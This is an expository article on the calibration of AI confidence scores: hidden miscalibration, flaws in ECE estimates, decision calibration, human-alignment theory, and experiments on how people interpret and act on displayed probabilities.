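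Everyone in the study used the same simulated AI, which mixed calibrated and miscalibrated advice, so no one used a calibrated system and then a miscalibrated one. They also saw the puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so the 20-point and 2-point gains come from different puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning and question difficulty may have affected the results. Having many participants doesn't help much with this, because the comparison uses only 15 puzzles.

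### Right on average, wrong for you

Suppose A and B are the same network with different scores attached. The network gets 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. B's score separates the easy questions from the hard ones, while A's is 70% on every question. A's score is therefore 25 points below the network's accuracy on the easy questions and 25 points above it on the hard ones. These errors cancel, so A's reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

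This can harm someone who asks only hard questions. If they would get 60% right alone, they may see A's 70% and follow a model that is right 45% of the time.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such cancelling errors in 12 language models on four benchmarks. Their method learns to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the errors within each neighbourhood. This finds regions where a model is overconfident or underconfident without anyone naming the topics in advance. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worst region than overall. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average.

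The problem varied a lot between models. Some were about equally overconfident on all kinds of questions, which an ordinary correction can fix. When a model was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, corrections based on the confidence score alone improved overall calibration but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. The study tested base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into chatbots, so the figures may not apply to the products people use.

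Sometimes the group is easy to identify. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English. *Calibrated?* (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where it made no difference to the correct answer. This often worsened calibration, most consistently when the patient was gay. It also lowered the AUC of one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, by up to 3.7 points, but raised GPT-5.1's.

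One remedy is multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups, including groups that overlap. If medicine is one of the groups, as in an example from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), a user can trust the score on average across medical questions. The guarantee is still an average, and it covers only the groups that someone chose to include. (Those groups can also depend on how confident the user is.)

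### When the mix of cases changes

A score that is right only on average can also become wrong when the mix of cases changes. If the share of easy questions drops from a half to a tenth, the network's accuracy falls to 50%, but A still displays 70%, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.20. A user who follows A now does worse than they would alone. B's accuracy also falls to 50%, but its 95% answers are still right 95% of the time and its 45% answers 45% of the time, so it remains perfectly calibrated. Its user gets 63.5% right.

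Better discrimination partly protected B, but only against this kind of change. If users start asking a new type of question that B answers incorrectly with 95% confidence, its calibration fails too.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* works through an example in which the share of positive cases changes, as when a spam filter starts to receive a different proportion of spam. ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly, so someone who monitors only accuracy could miss the loss of calibration. If the new proportion is known, adding a constant to every prediction's log-odds corrects the scores. The guide also cites evidence that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new setting can recover most of the lost calibration.

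For language models, the evidence on whether calibration carries over to new data is mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to give their confidence before and after reasoning. Training on maths problems also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a method that had a good ECE on familiar data, but when the researchers fitted it on one maths dataset and tested it on another, it did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities.

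### A good ECE can come from the bins

Users and buyers usually see only an estimate of a model's calibration error, and that estimate depends on how the researchers sorted the answers into bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers 81% confidence and gets 91% of them right, and gives the other half 89% confidence and gets 79% right. Its confidence is off by 10 points in both halves, and the more confident answers are less accurate. But a single bin from 80% to 90% has a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the estimated ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies this binning effect as one of two sources of error in the estimate. The other is random error, which grows as narrower bins leave fewer answers in each.

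No choice of bins fully solves this problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without making assumptions about the model. Binning is also difficult for language models because they use so few distinct confidence values. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers, which left most bins sparse or empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

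Even when computed exactly, ECE can change sharply after a tiny change in the scores. Suppose a model is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence, so its ECE is zero. If the score becomes 50.1% when the answer is right and 49.9% when it is wrong, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because every answer at 50.1% is right and every answer at 49.9% is wrong. Yet a user who knows how to read the new scores can now tell every right answer from every wrong one, which was impossible when every score was 50%. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticizes ECE for this kind of sensitivity.

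The choice of bins doesn't always matter. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared correction methods for models that label the parts of an image, and the methods ranked the same with anywhere from 20 to 50 bins. An ECE is more reliable for comparing methods on plenty of data than for estimating how far off a particular score is.

### Calibrating for the decision

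A calibrated score can also leave out information the user needs to make a decision. A skin-lesion classifier might give 80% confidence to "harmless mole" and be right 80% of the time. Whether to do a biopsy depends on how much of the other 20% is melanoma, which the user can't learn from the calibration of the top answer. Calibrating the full set of probabilities would solve the problem, but the data needed grows exponentially with the number of possible diagnoses.

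Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a requirement that is easier to meet. A decision-maker has a loss ℓ for each combination of action and outcome, and a rule δ that turns a prediction p̂ into an action. The predictions are decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

for every loss and rule in a chosen set. Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the average loss a hospital would calculate in advance by trusting the predictions, and the right side is the average loss it actually suffers.

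A user who always picks the action with the lowest predicted loss then has two guarantees. They could not do better by acting as though they had one of the other losses in the set, and they know their average loss in advance. If the number of possible actions is limited, the amount of data required stays manageable. Zhao and colleagues also show that ordinary calibration of the top answer gives these guarantees for one narrow kind of choice, between accepting an answer and saying "I don't know" at a fixed loss.

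They tested the method on images of seven skin conditions, where the decision was whether to treat. Before the correction, the true loss was generally much higher than the predicted loss. Afterwards the two almost matched. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, the decisions improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was in predicting their loss more accurately.

Decision calibration doesn't rule out a useless score either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a constant prediction of the average satisfies it perfectly, so they also check that their correction doesn't increase the squared error. A related measure in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) has the same limitation. It is the payoff a user loses by trusting the scores instead of making the best possible use of them. For the user who gets 60% right alone, the loss is zero with A and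 7.5 points with the overconfident C, although they end up with 70% either way.

In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) strengthened the case for trusting decision-calibrated predictions. They showed that a cautious user who knows only that the predictions are decision calibrated, and who wants the best result in the worst situation consistent with that, should act as if the predictions were correct. With weaker forms of calibration, the user may have to act on a more pessimistic version of the prediction instead.

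All of these results are about what users *should* do with a score, which is to take it at face value, and their guarantees apply only to people who do. For someone who reads 90% as 79%, the results show only that they would have done at least as well by believing the number. Like the argument for a simple threshold, the results also assume that the user's action depends on the prediction alone. Zhao and colleagues say that covering other decisions would take tools like multicalibration.

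## Why can calibrated scores mislead a person who has knowledge of their own?

A doctor who has examined a patient often knows things the model doesn't, so her decision depends on more than the score. Extra knowledge can only help an ideal reasoner, but the score can still mislead the doctor, because it can be calibrated over all cases without being calibrated over those where she feels sure.

In a constructed example, a doctor and a model each judge whether a patient has a lung infection. The model gives the probability of "yes" as 0.4 or 0.6, where 0.4 is the same as a "no" with 60% confidence. Before seeing that number, the doctor has either low or high confidence in "yes". The four combinations are equally common.

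| Model's probability of "yes" | Doctor's confidence in "yes" | Share of cases that are "yes" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 10% | No |
| 0.4 | High | 70% | Yes |
| 0.6 | Low | 80% | Yes |
| 0.6 | High | 40% | No |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since the 10% and 70% rates average to its score of 40%, and the 80% and 40% rates average to its score of 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because 55% of cases are "yes" when it is high and 45% when it is low. Yet when both lean towards "yes", the answer is usually "no". This could happen if the doctor and the model both mistake old scars for infection, but usually only one of them detects the genuine signs.

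| Policy | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Best answer in every row | 75% |
| "Yes" unless both are low | 70% |
| Follow the model | 60% |
| Follow the doctor's own leaning | 55% |
| "Yes" only when both are high | 45% |

To get 75% right, the doctor has to say "yes" if she is doubtful and "no" if she is sure when the model gives 0.6. Few people would do that without seeing the first table. If she never switches from "yes" to "no" when her own confidence or the model's is higher, she can get at most 70% right.

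### The impossibility theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibration can't rule out cases like this. In their set-up, a person sees everything the model sees and possibly more. The person forms a level of confidence in "yes", sees the model's probability of "yes", and then decides yes or no, with a higher payoff when the decision matches the outcome. The two researchers assume that people's confidence comes in a few distinct levels, as earlier behavioural studies found.

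They also assume that a rational person trusts a prediction more when confidence in it is higher. A doctor who treats a patient when she and the model both put the chance of benefit at 0.7 would also treat the patient if both put it at 0.8. They call a policy with this property monotone.

The theorem is that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated, the chance of "yes" rises overall with the person's confidence, and every monotone policy still does worse than the best policy. The proof needs only one model score and two levels of human confidence. Suppose that, at the same model score, the chance of "yes" is above the threshold set by the stakes when the person is less confident and below it when the person is more confident. The best policy is then to choose "yes" when the person is less confident and "no" when the person is more confident, which no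 monotone policy does. Calibration allows this because it fixes only the average of the two chances.

In the doctor's case, the score is 0.6, the chances are 80% and 40%, and the threshold is 50%. This pattern harms her decisions only if the threshold is between 40% and 80%. If a wrong "yes" lost six times what a right one gained, for example, the threshold would be 86%, and she should always say "no", which is a monotone policy.

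The problem can remain even when the score equals the true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs, which is normally the goal of machine learning. One of the proof's constructions uses such a score, and the theorem still holds because the person's confidence also reflects information the model doesn't have. The constructions are artificial, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge, so they don't show how common the problem is.

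In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) drop the monotone assumption and allow any fixed rule for turning two calibrated predictions into a decision. They call a rule reliable if, in every setting, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two parties. They prove that a reliable rule must always defer to the same party, except when the other is certain. Neither averaging the two probabilities nor following the more confident party is reliable. Saying "yes" only when both parties lean that way is also unreliable. In the doctor's case, that rule is right 45% of the time, which is worse than either party alone.

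A calibrated prediction generally stops being calibrated once the other party's prediction is known. The model's score of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.8 when the doctor is doubtful and 0.4 when she is sure. Peng and colleagues find that combining predictions can work if the two parties' predictions are independent, or if someone has data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes together, such as the doctor's first table.

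### Human alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property that would remove the difficulty, which they call human alignment. (It has nothing to do with whether an AI system's goals match human values.) Let b be the model's probability of "yes" and h the person's confidence level. The score is perfectly aligned if

P(yes | b′, h′) ≤ P(yes | b″, h″) whenever b′ ≤ b″ and h′ ≤ h″

Under this condition, the chance of "yes" never falls when both kinds of confidence rise or stay the same. The doctor's model breaks it twice. When she is sure, the chance of "yes" falls from 70% to 40% as the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. When the score is 0.6, the chance falls from 80% to 40% as her confidence rises.

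If a score is perfectly aligned, some monotone policy is optimal. Real scores only come close, so there is a looser version. A score is α-aligned if no fall is larger than α, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. The best monotone policy then loses at most

α × [u(yes, yes) − u(no, yes) + 1.5 × (u(no, no) − u(yes, no))]

Here u is the payoff, with the decision written first and the outcome second. If a right decision has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit is 2.5α, so an alignment error of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. For larger errors, the limit is too loose to be much use. The doctor's model has an error of 0.4, so the limit is 100 points, but the actual loss is 5.

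Alignment depends only on the order of the scores. Relabelling the model's 0.4 as 0.1 and its 0.6 as 0.9 would ruin its calibration but leave its alignment unchanged. For the same reason, a correction that keeps the scores in order can fix calibration without fixing alignment.

### Calibrating for each level of the user's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that multicalibration produces alignment if the groups within which the score is calibrated are the levels of the person's own confidence. The proof is short. Suppose that at every level of confidence, the share of "yes" cases is within α/2 of the score. Then for any b′ ≤ b″,

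P(yes | b′, h′) ≤ b′ + α/2 ≤ b″ + α/2 ≤ P(yes | b″, h″) + α

So the chance of "yes" never falls by more than α. (As in the looser definition of alignment, the full theorem allows for setting aside a few cases at each level.)

A perfectly multicalibrated system would show the doctor 10%, 70%, 80% or 40% instead of 40% or 60%. She could then answer "yes" when the score is above 50% and "no" otherwise, and be right 75% of the time.

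The system can only do this if it asks for her confidence first and uses it to choose the number. A displayed 80% then means 80% whether she felt sure or not, so her confidence level adds nothing and a simple threshold is again the best way to decide. She may still know something that her confidence level doesn't capture. But if she treats the new number as an independent second opinion and shifts it towards her own view, she counts her confidence twice.

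### Four tasks and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in other researchers' data, which contained 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US on four tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or identifying the city in a photograph. Alignment was nearly perfect on the cities task. It was worst on judging people's incomes from census data, where the largest fall was about 0.30. The cities task was also the only one where people with advice told "yes" cases from "no" cases better than the model did alone. But a comparison of four tasks is weak evidence, and misalignment and miscalibration tended to occur together, so either could explain the result.

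*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment that held calibration fixed while 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The player said how likely a randomly picked card was to be red and guessed its colour. The AI then gave its own probability of red, and the player could revise both answers. Players won a point if their final guess was right and lost one if it was wrong.

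For each probability the AI gave, there were two types of pile, one with more red cards than the AI's number implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The errors cancelled, so the AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Three groups of about 100 people played with this same AI, but the researchers chose the 21 visible cards differently for each group:

- **Random:** The cards were a fair sample of the pile.
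- **Exaggerated:** If the pile was redder than the AI's number, the sample favoured red, and if it was blacker, the sample favoured black.
- **Reversed:** The sample favoured black when the pile was redder than the AI's number, and red when it was blacker.

Reversing the cards damages alignment because players tend to feel more confident of red in the piles where red is less likely than the AI's score suggests. A fourth group of 100 people played with reversed cards and a realigned AI, whose scores the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 other players.

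| Group | Largest alignment error | Measured calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Reversed, realigned AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The main measure was how often the final guess was right, meaning that it matched the pile's majority colour. When the first guess was wrong, players in the random and exaggerated groups ended up right at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the reversed group. When the first guess was right, they ended up right 1 or 2 points less often. Realignment raised the share of right final guesses by only 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong, and the evidence for this increase was strong only when the first guess was right.

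### What explains the card-game result?

The theory suggests that misalignment reduces the accuracy of even the best monotone policy. The paper on the card game describes this loss as proportional to the largest alignment error, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on the loss, which is 15 points of accuracy for the random group and 50 for the reversed group. In an appendix to the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the accuracy of the best monotone guesses in each group and found that it hardly differed. The accuracy of players' actual final guesses differed more, so a less accurate best policy can't explain most of the effect.

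Calibration can't explain the difference between the groups either, because measured calibration error was lowest in the groups with reversed cards. The quality of the players' own information may also have mattered, since the best guess from the visible cards alone was right 73.9% of the time in the random group and about 69% in the others. But that doesn't easily explain why the exaggerated group did much better than the reversed group after a wrong first guess, because its cards were barely better.

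A more likely explanation is that the AI was right more often when the players were wrong. If a pile is 46% red, black is the better guess. In the exaggerated group, the AI might say 38%. The pile is redder than that, so the sample favours red, and the player may wrongly guess red. The AI's number is below 50%, so it favours black and can correct the mistake. Whenever exaggeration leads a player towards the wrong colour, the AI's number favours the right one.

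Suppose the AI says 54% for the same pile in the reversed group. The pile is blacker than that, so the sample again favours red, and the player guesses red. This time the AI agrees, so the player has no reason to reconsider. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that players and the AI disagreed more in the better-aligned groups, and they suggest that this gave players more room to improve.

The design changed both alignment and the overlap in errors, so the 15-point difference can't be attributed to alignment alone. The comparison with the realigned AI, where the gain was 2 points, isolates the effect of alignment better because only the scores changed, not the method of choosing cards.

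### When people and the model struggle with the same cases

An earlier experiment suggested that overlapping errors matter. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions, choosing for each one between their own answer and the model's. Half saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

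Showing the model's confidence affected people's reliance as intended. Participants who didn't see the confidence switched to the model's answer about equally often whether the model was confident or not, while those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80%. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so they made few mistakes that it could correct. When its confidence was low, their answers were no better than the model's. On average, people were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so a typical participant would have done best by always following it.

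In half the conditions, participants knew the person's marital status, which was left out of the model's inputs. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model. But leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little useful extra information. With only nine people in each of its eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

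### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong with a perfectly aligned score. Suppose a doctor and a model read the same X-ray, have no other evidence, and both correctly put the chance of infection at 80%. The model's score adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 80%. If she treats it as independent evidence, starting from even odds, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If acting gains one unit when the patient is infected and loses six otherwise, she should act only above 86%, but she now acts on cases that lose an average of 0.4 units each. This happens even though both predictions are calibrated, the score is aligned, and her policy is monotone.

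Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, advice helps even someone who makes this mistake. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong enough one improves them. If the overlap is high, either the person or the AI does better alone than the person does with advice.

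Radiologists appear to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities for various conditions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions made their assessments better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their assessments, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

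The model of behaviour that fitted the data best had radiologists giving the AI too little weight and also treating its prediction as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues show that too little weight alone would still leave them better off with the AI than without it. Treating the two as independent can leave them worse off. (Their self-assessment may matter as well, since radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI than equally accurate colleagues, as *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found.)

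Misalignment and double counting need different remedies. Realigning the scores makes a good monotone policy possible but does not ensure that people choose it. It may also make double counting worse, because a realigned score already includes the person's own confidence.

### Is it rational to trust a higher score more?

People behave roughly as the theorem assumes. In the four-task data, people moved further towards "yes" when the model gave "yes" a higher probability, whatever their initial confidence. In the card game, the share of players whose final guess was red rose with both their own confidence and the AI's. But these are averages across people, and nobody played enough rounds to show whether individual players were consistent.

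It is less clear whether such behaviour is rational. The argument for it considers a single patient, whom the doctor should have been at least as willing to treat if she and the model had both been more confident and nothing else had changed. But patients about whom both are confident may differ from other patients in many ways, including whether they have an old scar on the lung. A doctor who has the first table and wants to be right as often as possible should say "no" when her confidence and the model's are both high. The assumption therefore describes someone who hasn't learned how to interpret the two kinds of confidence together.

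The set-up also reduces everything the person knows to a confidence level. A real doctor might recognize the scar and know that scars cause the model to make errors. She could then override the model in those cases and trust it in others, without considering her own confidence.

### How long would it take to learn?

People might learn from experience when to follow the model, and alignment affects how much experience they need. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured this by regret, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who uses the best policy from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B possible model scores and T decisions, they proved that any learner faces some situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to

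√(H × B × T)

If the score is perfectly aligned, a simple algorithm can keep regret to the order of

√(H × T × log T)

With alignment, the bound no longer depends on the number of possible scores. The best policy for each level of human confidence is then to say "yes" above some score and "no" below it, so the learner only has to find one cut-off per level, rather than the right decision for every combination of score and confidence. With four levels and ten scores, that means finding 4 cut-offs instead of 40 decisions. When there are few levels of human confidence relative to the number of decisions, the bound improves further and no longer depends on H either.

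The card game shows how hard the unaligned problem is. Twelve AI scores and four levels of confidence make 48 combinations, but each player had only 24 rounds. No player could have seen them all, let alone learned what to do in each.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms, not people, on records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. On every task except the census one, algorithms that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The cut-off method needs only a weaker form of alignment, in which the chance of "yes" rises with the score at each fixed level of human confidence, but the census task did not meet even this condition. The doctor's case does not meet it either, because when she is sure, "yes" becomes less likely as the score rises. In her case, a learner looking for cut-offs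 would settle on the policy that gets 70% right and miss the one that gets 75%.

The results also assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. A bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### What alignment costs

Realigning a score requires records of the model's score, the person's confidence before seeing it, and the outcome. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that one method works if the amount of data grows with the number of confidence levels and with the inverse square of the permitted alignment error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes at least four times as much data. The method needs even more data if some confidence level is rare.

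Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 recorded outcomes. Four levels of confidence with five score bins each give 20 rates to estimate, which takes roughly 7,700 outcomes. Ordinary recalibration can sometimes be done with about 50.

In the card game, the researchers realigned the AI using the exact share of red cards in every pile. Real applications lack this kind of information. A hospital would learn only whether each patient turned out to have the disease, which is much noisier. Even with the exact shares and 302 extra players, the largest alignment error fell only from 0.20 to 0.12.

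A realigned system also has to ask for the user's confidence before showing each answer. This takes time, and someone who reports their confidence carelessly may get the wrong score. If the data comes from many users, the score is calibrated for what "high" confidence means to them on average, which may not be what it means to a particular doctor. The data would also go out of date as users gain experience.

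A less demanding option is to use the records to choose between models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest measuring how well each candidate model is aligned with its users and preferring one that combines good alignment with good performance. This still requires a sample of users' confidence ratings, but users don't have to give ratings once the chosen model is in use.

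## How do people read a confidence score given as a number?

A user who sees "90%" beside an answer could take it to mean the chance that this answer is right, how often the model is right in general, or self-assurance, as when a friend says "I'm 90% sure". Model confidence is meant to be the first of these, but users can't tell that from the percentage alone.

### 90% of what?

People also misread probabilities in weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. To a meteorologist, it means that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days when conditions are like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed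 by rain in 30% of the area. Under both readings, rain is certain and only its time or place is in doubt. A few people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the form of the statement. The probability of a single event doesn't specify a reference class (the set of cases the percentage refers to), so listeners supply their own. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. People who had lived with probabilistic weather forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the meteorologists' meaning (r = 0.2).

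A calibrated model's confidence score is the share of correct answers among all the answers it gives with that score. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted the scores in several ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

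These readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives ten pieces of advice about a medicine and marks the response "90%". Someone who thinks 90% of the response is accurate will expect one mistake and trust the rest. Someone who thinks the system has checked the response has no reason to check it again. The intended reading is that the response has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the number doesn't indicate how much of it would be wrong.

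When a language model reports its own confidence, it may be reasonable to read the number as self-assurance. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives its conclusion in its title. Its prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100, but then describes 70 as "moderately confident" and 100 as "totally certain". The resulting number could reflect how firmly the model holds to an answer more than how often such answers are right.

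Some evidence suggests that misreadings make little difference to what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked what probability of rain would make people take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among people who chose the meteorologists' meaning, 54% among those who chose "30% of the time" and 51% among those who chose "30% of the area". *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people numerical ratings of the quality of an AI system's explanations and sometimes relabelled the same numbers as "AI confidence". Relabelling them hardly affected people's accuracy or how often they over-relied on the system. But neither result shows whether people would check an answer less carefully if they thought the system had already verified it.

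### Stating the reference class

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that states the reference class. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested something similar with 50 people who judged whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. After a first judgment, each person saw an AI system's answer with either no confidence score or one given as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Someone shown the frequency might read that out of 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign.

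When people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer at higher confidence only if they saw the confidence as a frequency. When they saw it as a percentage, calibrated or raw, higher confidence had no detectable effect on switching. The census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where people did follow confident predictions more often, also displayed confidence as frequencies.

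The wording in the skin-cancer study makes this result hard to interpret, however. If "samples like this" means cases with the same score, the AI would call all 100 benign, and 72 of them would be. The researchers instead multiplied by 0.72 twice, which gives 51. Squaring the scores exaggerates the difference between high and low ones, because 95% only drops to about 90 correct cases out of 100. People may have responded to the more extreme numbers rather than to the clearer reference class. Each version also had only about a dozen participants. The frequency version didn't stop people from accepting bad advice either. When the AI was wrong and people had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 57% of the time with frequencies and 44% with no score, a difference that could easily be chance.

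### Does 90% feel like 79%?

Even a user who knows what a percentage refers to may not give it its full weight. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people choose between gambles as if they had replaced each probability with a "decision weight". The weights are generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities are small. The usual formula comes from a later paper by Tversky and Kahneman (1992):

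w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and γ sets the amount of distortion. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which an international survey had found for people in the US. At that value, 0.9^γ is 0.928 and 0.1^γ is 0.195. Their sum is 1.123, and raising it to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.177. Dividing 0.928 by 1.177 gives 0.79, so a stated 90% counts as about 79%.

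| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 4% | 17% | 33% | 46% | 60% | 79% | 95% |

These weights describe how people choose between gambles with known probabilities, not how likely they believe the outcomes are. Someone who would accept a sure $79 in place of a 90% chance of $100 may know that the chance is 90% and simply dislike the risk of getting nothing. The formula also gives heads and tails on a fair coin a weight of 46% each, whereas someone who believes the coin is fair gives each side a 50% chance.

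A decision weight of 79% therefore shows that people may act as though the chance were lower, but not that they think it is. Either way, someone might turn down an answer given with 90% confidence when a mistake would be serious. Assuring them that 90% means 90% could help if they doubted the number, but not if they already believed it. The theory also assumes that people accept the stated probability, whereas a chatbot user may discount it because they suspect the model is overconfident.

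### Calibration in the rain and loan experiments

Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration, or an adjustment that reverses the weighting, changes what people do. Besides the rain experiment, they ran one in which 175 people acted as loan officers, with 35 people per version of the system. For each of 20 applications, participants rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the model's probability of repayment and could revise their rating. They then learned whether the borrower had repaid. Good decisions earned up to 10 cents each, and bad ones lost up to the same amount.

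Both experiments compared raw scores, calibrated scores, and versions of each adjusted for the weighting. A fifth version showed probabilities similar to the calibrated and adjusted ones, but with random outcomes. Calibration cut the ECE for loans from 0.064 to 0.006, and the improvement for rain was similar.

Calibration alone had no detectable effect on reported trust or on how closely people's decisions followed the scores, measured as the correlation between each person's ratings and the model's predictions. With calibration, that correlation was slightly higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. Adjusting the calibrated scores for the weighting raised the correlation significantly in both experiments but still had no detectable effect on trust. For loans, adjusting the calibrated scores was not significantly better than adjusting the raw scores.

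These null results are weak evidence that calibration has no effect. With 30 to 35 people in each group, a standard test reliably detects only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and it would miss a difference of 0.3 more than three-quarters of the time. Calibration also changed the scores only slightly. For rain, the average correction was about nine percentage points, or roughly a third of a step on the five-point scale people used to rate their decisions.

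Correlation is also a poor way to detect the effects of calibration. It doesn't change if every score goes up by ten points, even though this could ruin the model's calibration. The correction in these experiments was more complex, but it never reversed the order of two scores. The correlation might therefore have stayed much the same even if people had followed both sets of scores faithfully.

The stronger correlation after adjustment doesn't mean people made better decisions. Someone planning a picnic might sensibly cancel only when the chance of rain is above 50%. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this person's decisions have a correlation of 0.87 with them. Someone whose willingness to cancel rises steadily with the forecast chance of rain has a correlation of 1 without deciding any better. The bonuses in the loan experiment could have shown whether decisions improved,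 but Nizri and colleagues report only the overall average, $0.31 out of a possible $2.

The adjustment might also have worked because more extreme scores are easier to follow, which has nothing to do with prospect theory. The formula for reversing the weighting turns 10% into about 5% and 90% into 99.8%, although an exact reversal would turn 90% into 97%. The version with random outcomes doesn't rule out this explanation, because its users saw after every case that the scores were useless. The adjusted scores also deliberately overstate high probabilities, so they would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

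In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images, and performance was better with a calibrated version. The uncalibrated version gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong, so its scores were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination, rather than calibration itself, could therefore explain the improvement.

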